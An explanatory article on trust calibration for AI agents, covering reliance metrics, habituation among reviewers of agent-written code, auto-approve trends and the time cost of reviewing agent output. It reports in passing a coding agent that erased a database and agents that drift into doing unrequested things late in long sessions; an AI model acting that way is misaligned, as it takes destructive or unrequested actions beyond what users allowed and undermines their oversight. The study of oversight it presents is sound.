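# How users calibrate their trust in AI agents: over-trust, over-checking and the cost of review

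## What does it mean to trust an AI agent the right amount?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, browsing the web or editing files, whereas a chatbot returns an answer and leaves the user to act on it. If people accept everything an agent produces, some mistakes get through, but if they check everything, they may save little time. Researchers studied a version of this problem in cockpits and factories long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

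### Four points of oversight

Take a small office errand. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day and gives the booking to a research prototype from Microsoft that operates a web browser. The employee can oversee the agent at four points:

- **Approving the plan.** The agent drafts its steps in plain sentences. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot, and the agent does not start until the employee accepts.
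- **Approving each action.** At the payment page the agent stops, and the employee enters the card details and allows the booking.
- **Watching and interrupting.** The browser is visible throughout, so the employee can take over midway and pick a different seat.
- **Reviewing the result.** Afterwards the employee goes back through the agent's steps to confirm that it booked the right shuttle.

Products differ in when they ask for the user's approval. Magentic-UI asks only before high-stakes steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Such a request is called an approval prompt, and a setting that lets the agent act without one is called auto-approve.

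For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers put effort into planning with the agent and talked most about reviewing its output, but they rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Some also set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, so later checks have less to catch. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the interviews show what experienced developers do in one kind of workplace and are weak evidence of how common each habit is elsewhere.

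### Trust, reliance and verification

How closely someone checks an AI agent's work depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or a person) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using an AI agent's output or letting its action go ahead.

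Lee and See separate trust from reliance because other factors come between them. In the model they adopt from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who doubts a system may also have to rely on it anyway. For example, an employee with two minutes left to book may accept the agent's choice despite serious misgivings. Heavy use of an agent is therefore weak evidence that its users trust it, and a high score on a trust questionnaire is weak evidence that they rely on it sensibly.

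Verification means checking an output or action before relying on it. A user can check and then accept, accept without checking, or refuse without checking. How much people check depends on the stakes and time pressure as well as on how much they trust the agent.

Checking also does not guarantee that a person finds the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the tests that participants could run. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers therefore distinguish between how careful people feel, what checking they visibly do, and whether they resolve the defect. These were short laboratory exercises, mostly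 with intermediate programmers, so the miss rate may well be different at work, but the gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy is harder to attribute to the setting.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Lee and See draw this as a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and points below it represent distrust.

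Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, for the behaviour that tends to follow from too much or too little trust. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With an AI agent, over-reliance means accepting an output or action that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing work that was right.

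Neither error is necessarily the user's fault alone. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without considering how it affects the people left supervising it, and argue that this promotes both misuse and disuse.

The right amount of trust depends on more than its overall level. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the machine's ability barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether the user trusts particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. Suppose an agent books trains well but handles refunds badly. A user with moderate trust in the agent as a whole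 may be about right on average while trusting it too little with trains and too much with refunds.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had begun to make such distinctions. One described learning what the agent usually gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. Another had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour in one session, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. If that observation holds, the right amount of trust in the same agent on the same project is lower late in a session than at its start.

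### Measuring appropriate reliance

Attitudes are hard to score as right or wrong, so experiments mostly score behaviour. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) sets out the usual scheme. An output is either correct or incorrect, and the user either accepts or rejects it. Researchers then measure the share of correct outputs that the user accepts and the share of incorrect outputs that the user rejects. Reliance is fully appropriate when both reach 100%, which the paper notes is difficult to achieve in practice.

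An example shows why a single rate is not enough. An agent takes 100 actions, and 90 are right. Ana accepts 90 of the 100 at random, while Ben accepts exactly the 90 that are right. The table shows Ana's average result and, for comparison, two extreme users.

| User | Actions accepted | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected | Wrong actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (accepts 90 at random) | 90 | 81 of 90 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 |
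| Ben (accepts the 90 right ones) | 90 | 90 of 90 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 10 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 of 90 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 |

Ana and Ben both accept 90% of the actions, the same as the agent's success rate, so you couldn't tell them apart from a log of approvals. But only Ben can tell good actions from bad. To see the difference, add the share of right actions each user accepts to the share of wrong actions they reject. For anyone who accepts at random, the total is 100% on average, however often they accept. Ana's rates are 90% and 10%, and those of someone who tosses a coin are 50% and 50%. The total is also 100% for the two extreme users, who accept everything or nothing. A total above 100% suggests that the user's choices carry some information about which actions are right.

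People who accept an AI's recommendations equally often can get very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. The person's final accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

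Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the point into a formal measure. They split a person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The calculation needs four scores:

- *R*₀, the score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it
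- *R*, the best score anyone could reach with the information available
- *R*ᵐ, the best score anyone could reach while following the AI as often as this person does
- *B*, the person's actual score

Reliance loss is (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/(*R* − *R*₀), and discrimination loss is (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

In Ana's case, each right action accepted and each wrong one rejected earns one point, and we assume that a careful reader could tell them apart. Accepting everything scores 90, so *R*₀ is 90. Ben scores 100, so *R* is 100, and since he accepts 90 actions, as Ana does, *R*ᵐ is also 100. Ana scores 81 + 1 = 82, which is less than if she had accepted everything. Her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is 18/10, or 1.8, because she loses 18 points when good judgement could have added only 10. Separating the two losses matters because they have different remedies. Telling Ana that the agent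 is right 90% of the time would not help, because she already accepts at that rate. She needs either better evidence about individual actions or more reason to look at it.

These measures are hard to apply to agents because they require knowing the user's own answer. A user who agrees with the AI may have relied on it or may already have thought the same thing, so Guo and colleagues count reliance only where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided alone before seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers measure how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right rejected bad advice. But people rarely complete a task such as booking a shuttle themselves before giving it to an agent. Studies of agents therefore need another method, such as planting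 known errors in the agent's work, as Dissanayake and colleagues did.

Scoring by outcomes can also penalize a user for a sensible choice. Passi and colleagues quote a case in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, that is a good choice even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. A *strategy-graded* measure counts it as appropriate reliance because the AI was more likely to be right, while an *outcome-graded* measure counts it as an error. Calibrated trust should be judged by the strategy-graded standard. A user with calibrated trust will still let some mistakes through, so a single missed error does not prove that the user trusted too much.

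### What agents add to the older problem

Most of this work concerns a person who accepts or rejects one piece of advice. An agent takes a series of linked actions, so errors build up. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row, and each is right 90% of the time independently of the others, the task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so the true figure may be higher, but a user who judges reliability from single steps will still tend to overrate the finished job. Actions can also be acceptable individually but wrong in combination. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent left to itself would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. A user who approved each step separately would not see the conflict.

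Some actions cannot be undone. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that erased a database. Such actions seem to be a small share of the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). This figure is an estimate, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, often with little view of the surrounding system. Even at that rate, the sample would contain about 8,000 such actions. The two rates count a deleted database and a misnamed file as one error each, whereas the scores in Guo and colleagues' method can give the database its proper weight. Irreversibility also changes when oversight is useful. A person reviewing the result can catch a wrong pick-up spot while there is still time to change it, but has to step in before the agent runs a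 deletion without a backup.

Finally, an agent's work is often partly right. It may book the right shuttle on the right day but choose the wrong seat. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that accept-or-reject measures fail in such cases, because people keep some parts of an output, change others, and go back and forth with the system before settling on a final version. They suggest measuring how much of the output remains in that version, or whether the user achieved their goal. Neither measure is a complete substitute, because a user may keep every word of a report either because it was all correct or because they never read it, and an employee who reaches the office on time may have had to pay for a second seat.

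## Why do users swing between too much trust and too much checking?

The same person can alternate between over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose an employee has an agent book a shuttle every week. The first bookings are all correct, so the employee stops reading the agent's steps. Then the agent books the wrong day and the employee misses a meeting. For the next few weeks, they check every date, price and address, which takes almost as long as booking by hand. Eventually they either tire of checking or see enough correct bookings to relax, and the cycle can start again.

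No published study appears to have followed the same people through this whole cycle. Some researchers have observed the same people for months but didn't record when the agent failed. Others have shown failures to only some of their participants, in sessions of less than half an hour. Observing the same people shows whether their checking changed, but comparing randomly assigned groups is a better way to show that a failure caused the change.

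### Good results and less checking

The best evidence that people check less as they gain experience comes from code review. A coding agent can submit a change as a pull request, which a person reviews before it becomes part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of such requests, made by 400 people on GitHub over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten. The study compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

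Reviewers also wrote less. Yu and colleagues pooled all the reviews and divided them into ten equal groups by how many agent-written changes the reviewer had already reviewed.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

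The rise in approvals looks larger in this table partly because it compares the two ends of the trend. People who reviewed a lot may also make up more of the last tenth, so the 6.7-point rise between halves is more reliable.

Smaller jobs do not explain the shift, because the median size of the changes stayed flat. Reviewers also did not become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025 they approved 30.7% of agents' changes, against 37.8% of changes written by people in the same projects. By June they approved agents' changes about ten points more often, and approvals of human work had fallen to 29.1%. These approval rates cover the pool of reviewers each month and do not track individuals.

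Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for why reviewers approved more. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

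That argument assumes that comments are a good measure of inspection, which is doubtful. A reviewer who reads every line of a good change has little to comment on. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone read as carefully as before. All four main agents were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They partly address this by modelling each reviewer's approvals using both the date and the number of reviews already done. The number of reviews accounted for nearly all of the trend, but the two rise together in any one person's record and are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would produce better changes as their experience grew.

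There is less evidence for the backlog explanation. The median time from when a request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably spent waiting, and slower reviews were not clearly more likely to end in approval.

So the same people approved more and wrote less over time, as the first half of the cycle predicts. The records do not show whether a run of good results came first, or what happened after someone approved a bad change. Some of the 28% who became less approving may have done so after approving a bad change, but nobody has checked.

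Skipping a check can also be reasonable when the user plans to check the work later. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before they start work. Six said that they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. This person would have looked careless to someone who saw only the plan approvals. Another interviewee, however, said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

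Outside software there is little evidence of change over time, but unchecked use is common. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The sample included more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*), and the survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (TechInformed).

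This figure includes workers who had skipped checking only "rarely", though people often read it as the share who don't check. Among students in the survey, the equivalent figure was 76%, made up of 27% who had skipped checking rarely and 49% who had done so at least sometimes. The same person can also be careful at some times and careless at others. Employees with some AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), and also more likely to say that they usually or always engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%). Gillespie and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their survey cannot show that anyone's checking declined. Most of these employees were using general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and few would have been handing long tasks to an agent.

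### A visible failure and the loss of trust

The classic evidence that people turn against a machine after seeing it make mistakes is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The researchers first randomly assigned participants to see 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, make 15 forecasts of their own and see the results, do both, or do neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts for ten more students or on the model's.

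People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it in all four experiments that varied what people saw, including one where the alternative was another participant's forecasts. Avoiding the model usually cost them money. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and that group also tended to avoid it.

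Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower people's confidence in their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues call the reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

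Logg (2019) points out that others cite the paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it concerns what people do after seeing one err. The experiments also differ from the cycle of over-trust and over-checking in two ways. The model in the admissions task missed by about 23 percentile points on average, so participants saw steady errors and never the run of accurate forecasts that makes a later failure surprising. They also had to choose the model or the human for every forecast and could not use the model and check it, so the experiments show people abandoning a model rather than checking it more.

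Agent users can usually correct the agent's work, which may soften their reaction to its mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), a follow-up study, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. An employee who can change the date on a booking may therefore keep using the agent after a mistake that would have made them abandon a system they could not adjust.

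*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the sequence in the cycle. The researchers asked 364 people to act as either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Most participants saw the system make one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous, while a comparison group saw none. The researchers varied whether the mistake was mild or severe, and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

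The people who saw the mistake last had first seen 13 good results. Their average trust was 3.35 if the mistake was mild and 2.72 if it was severe, the lowest of any combination of timing and severity. Among the military operators, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final mistake than after no mistake. Among the moderators, the gap was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant.

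Freel and colleagues call the military result a sharp collapse, which is a strong term for a score slightly below the middle of the scale. The evidence that timing and severity compound each other is also weaker than the averages suggest, because the effect was not significant when the researchers left out the people who saw no mistakes (p = 0.08). Freel and colleagues also cite earlier robot studies with conflicting results on timing. In one, a late failure did the most damage, and in another, severe early mistakes did.

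Participants rated their trust straight after the last image, so those who saw a late mistake had no chance to see the system recover. Nobody knows whether their trust would still have been low the next day. The result may still matter for agents, because users often discover a mistake such as a wrong booking only when the task is over.

Both sets of experiments give good evidence that seeing errors lowers trust, but they compare different people and don't measure how far one person's trust falls when a failure follows months of good service. A long record of good service might make trust fall less, or it might make the failure more shocking.

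### After the failure

The next step in the cycle, checking everything, has the least evidence. Avoiding the agent may be just as common. Felder and colleagues summarize work by Feng, Yun and Wang, who found that novice developers swing between over-reliance on coding agents and avoiding them. More experienced developers kept control by delegating in detail and overseeing the work strategically. If that is right, the swing may be mostly a beginner's problem, and some users who lose trust check nothing because they have stopped using the agent.

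When people do describe checking more after a failure, they tend to describe checking one kind of work. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. One recalled mistakes in calculus and discrete mathematics, and now always rechecks the final result or the steps of a calculation. When asked which outputs they always verify, 68.0% of respondents chose facts, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% work-related output and 36.6% creative ideas. Checking selectively is more sensible than checking everything, because a chatbot's failure at calculus is weaker evidence about how well it does unrelated tasks, such as suggesting restaurants. But the survey collected people's recollections at a single point in time, and they may have forgotten a period of checking everything.

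Users who check heavily may stop because they get tired. A software team writing for Google Cloud describes developers who faced a constant stream of small approvals and began to click "Approve" reflexively, out of what the team calls "low-grade exhaustion". One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". These are first-hand accounts from a few people, without measurements. Neither account begins with a failure. The developers were answering prompts because the tool kept prompting them, so fatigue may set in without any earlier loss of trust. A test with planted dangerous commands would be needed to show that tired users let real harm through.

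Distrust after a mistake could also end because the agent does well again. Some of Freel and colleagues' participants saw a mistake on the first image and then 13 correct results. One wrote that the system went from a "bad AI tool" to a "surprisingly really good" one. Such recoveries were more common among the social media moderators than among the military operators, who often stayed wary if the first mistake was severe. One operator concluded that people should always check the system for errors. Participants were describing how their own views changed, which can't be seen from the trust scores alone, but the session lasted only about 14 minutes.

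Fatigue and renewed confidence look alike in a log, because in both cases the user approves more and inspects less. A user who has seen 50 correct bookings has some reason to relax, but a tired user may check less while still distrusting the agent. An agent that adapted to its user's trust would have to tell the two apart, because they call for different responses.

### Checking without distrust

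Pyae argues that the assumption behind this cycle, that people check because they distrust the system, is often wrong for frequent users. Pyae compares their checking to proofreading, which a careful writer does without suspecting any particular mistake. In this account, trust changes slowly with experience, while checking is a habit repeated with each use.

The main evidence is that participants' trust in the chatbot had almost no linear relationship with how much they said they double-check (a correlation of 0.01). They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and that they double-check information before acting on it. Of the participants, 36.6% agreed that they generally trust the answers and 67.3% agreed that they double-check. One participant described usually trusting the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, and always checking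 anyway.

Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of employees had at least once relied on AI without evaluating its output. This is compatible with Pyae's 67.3%, because Pyae asked what people generally do. The samples were also very different, since most of Pyae's participants were students and three-quarters came from computing or engineering.

However, the correlation is a weak test of the cycle, because the cycle describes changes within a person and Pyae compared different people at one time. For example, an accountant might have high trust in an agent but still check six outputs in ten because mistakes in accounts are expensive, while a designer might have low trust and also check six in ten. A survey of these two would find no link between trust and checking. But if the accountant's trust fell after a bad failure, they might start checking nine in ten, and if the designer's trust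 rose after a good month, they might check only three. Trust would then affect how much each of them checks, but a survey taken at one time would not show it.

The correlation of 0.01 is also uncertain. Five participants gave the same answer to every item, so they may not have been reading the questions. Without them, the correlation was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to +0.04), which is consistent with no relationship or with a modest one in the direction the cycle predicts. Pyae acknowledges that measuring trust and checking with a single question each makes a weak relationship harder to detect.

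Reviewing was already routine for the code reviewers, and they kept doing it throughout the seven months, but they approved more and wrote fewer comments. If the drop in comments reflects less careful reading, then a routine can keep people checking without keeping them thorough. A survey question about double-checking would not detect the difference, since someone who glances at a source and someone who reads it can both truthfully say they double-check.

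Pyae's argument still points to a flaw in the cycle explanation. A person who checks a lot may never have had a bad experience, so heavy checking is poor evidence of lost trust. A habit tied to a type of output, such as always checking numbers, might also last longer than vigilance that depends on how recently something went wrong. To find out, researchers would need to record what the same people check over several months, including what they do after the agent fails.

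### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Two-thirds of Pyae's participants said they preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. Yet many people give up that control when they use a coding agent. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

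Interruptions also rose with experience. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to step in midway. Experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong, and they may have a better sense of when they need to. Anthropic concludes that good oversight does not require approving every action, as long as the user can intervene when it matters.

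Some of its other findings fit this reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent had become that much more reliable, it would be reasonable to supervise it less closely. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. A user who has turned off approval prompts may therefore still be consulted when a decision is needed, though Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. The staff figures are also limited because they come from people who work for the agent's maker, and because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

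Users may instead have become complacent, and the extra interruptions may not be catching much. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. People also interrupted because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). An interruption can therefore be a sign of good supervision, impatience or a vague request.

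Turning on auto-approve may itself cause more interruptions, because a user who sees approval prompts can stop a bad action by refusing it, while a user without prompts has to interrupt. If nothing else changed and both types of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve on and 1% with it off for interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of sessions. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so something else probably changed too. Experienced users may have become more alert or, as Anthropic suggests, may have taken on harder tasks that need more human input.

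Other findings fit less well with the idea that users actively monitor agents. On Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build on its models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks go wrong more often, people are least involved where errors are most likely. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work. The longest stretches of unattended work are also growing. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that it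 partly reflects growing trust among heavy users, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

It is also unclear how much any individual changed. Anthropic plotted behaviour against the number of sessions a person had completed, and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Reaching 750 sessions before the study appeared in February would have taken about five sessions a day. Few casual users would do that, so the most experienced people in the graph are probably unlike most of those at the start, and may have been comfortable with auto-approve from early on. Approval prompts are also on by default, so some of the rise may come from people finding a setting they already wanted.

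To tell whether users are supervising better or becoming complacent, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong. Like Ana and Ben, who accepted the same number of actions, two users can interrupt equally often while only one catches the mistakes. A study that followed the same users from their first session, with known errors in some of the agent's work, could show whether the share of errors they catch rises or falls as they manually approve fewer actions. It could also record what each person does in the weeks after missing a mistake.

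## When does reviewing an agent's work cancel the time it saves?

An agent can finish in minutes a job that takes a person hours, but the person still has to check the result and redo it if it isn't good enough. Whether the agent saves time depends mostly on how long the check takes and how often the work passes.

### The break-even point

Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand. The agent takes *M* minutes, the user spends *R* minutes reviewing the result, and a share *w* of results is good enough to accept. The user does the rest again by hand. Every task then costs *M* + *R* minutes, and a share 1 − *w* of tasks costs another *H*, so the expected time per task is:

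*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

This is less than *H* only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. The user spends *M* + *R* minutes for a chance *w* of avoiding *H* minutes of work.

Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to book a shuttle by hand, while the agent takes two minutes and reviewing its booking takes three. If the employee redoes failed bookings by hand, delegating saves time on average when more than half of the bookings pass review. If 80% pass, delegating takes seven minutes on average. But an employee who has just missed a meeting because of a wrong booking might review for eight minutes. Delegating then takes at least ten minutes, so it cannot save time even if every booking is right.

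*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to professional work. The test, built for OpenAI, used tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own jobs. Other experts compared unlabeled outputs from an AI and a professional. The 220 tasks in the time analysis took an average of 404 minutes by hand, and review took an average of 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, which implies an *M* of about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate was 39%.

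The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is 44 minutes less than doing the task by hand, a speedup of 1.12. The break-even win rate is about 0.28. Even if every output were acceptable, the user would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, a speedup of 3.56.

The older models in the same analysis fall on both sides of the break-even point. Patwardhan and colleagues report the speedups below, and the times are calculated from the formula.

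| Model | Win rate | Expected minutes per task (404 by hand) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four and would have cost its user an hour per task.

A user can also ask the agent to try again after a failure instead of taking over. If each attempt has the same chance of passing, the expected time falls to (*M* + *R*)/*w*, which for GPT-5 is 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. For GPT-4o, repeated attempts make things worse, with a speedup of 0.46, because the break-even point for a second attempt is the same as for the first. Patwardhan and colleagues think the calculation underestimates the models' benefit, since a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But a task the agent has failed once is probably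 harder than average, so the second attempt may be more likely to fail.

### How much the result depends on the inputs

A saving of 44 minutes in 404 is small enough that modest changes to the inputs can remove or multiply it. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for GPT-5.

| Assumption | Expected minutes | Speedup | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in GDPval | 360 | 1.12 | 0.28 |
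| The agent finishes instantly | 355 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Review takes half as long | 305 | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| Review takes twice as long | 469 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Writing the request takes an hour | 420 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| The user accepts all but "bad" or "catastrophic" outputs | 185 | 2.18 | 0.28 |

A faster agent makes almost no difference here. Review time matters much more, but it is the least certain input because Patwardhan and colleagues based it on how long experts took to grade an output. Graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its reference files, compare at least two pieces of work and write a detailed justification. Someone reviewing a task they set themselves could skip some of that. But a user who will sign a report may need to confirm every figure in it, which graders didn't have to do to decide which piece was better.

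The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's prompts contained the full context for each task, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. A user who needs more than 44 minutes to collect and write down that context would finish the average task faster alone.

The last row of the table concerns the standard for accepting work. Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as how often the AI's output beat an expert's, which is a demanding test for an internal memo. When other experts reviewed the losing outputs, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A user who rejected only those would accept roughly 82% of GPT-5's work and finish in less than half the time. The same model can therefore save a lot of time or very little, depending on how good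 the work has to be.

Two features of the data affect the estimated saving in opposite directions. Professionals estimated their own hours by hand and other experts checked them, but the paper's appendix reports these times inconsistently. Its time analysis uses 404 minutes, while its summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes). With the longer time, GPT-5's speedup would be about 1.24. The calculation also multiplies an average failure rate by an average task length, which understates the time spent redoing work because models failed more often on longer tasks. Suppose half of a user's tasks take 100 minutes and pass 60% of the time, and the other half take 700 minutes and pass 20% of the time. The averages, 400 minutes and 40%, imply 240 minutes of redoing per task, but the true figure is 300. With GDPval's times for the agent and review, those 60 extra minutes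 turn a saving of 46 minutes per task into a loss of 14.

Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the review that human work would receive. If a manager would have spent 109 minutes reviewing a professional's version, the task takes 513 minutes by hand and 426 with GPT-5, a speedup of 1.20. The formula also treats every accepted output as correct, so it does not account for mistakes that the reviewer misses.

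### Newer agents

Acceptance rates have risen sharply since 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a GDPval score of 84.9% for the new model. If the agent and the reviewer each take as long as before, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes and the speedup rises to 2.3. Review then makes up 62% of the expected time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. As agents improve, people spend less time redoing work, and review becomes the largest part of the time that remains.

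The 84.9% includes ties, while the paper defines *w* by wins alone. This may not matter much, since most users would accept work as good as an expert's. A bigger concern is that the score may not carry over to new tasks. The 220 tasks have been public since 2025, so developers can tune their models to them. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, wrote more tasks of the same kind and kept them private. Five leading models score between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public tasks, but between 57.8% and 65.3% on Mercor's. If 65.3% is used as the acceptance rate, the speedup is about 1.6. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

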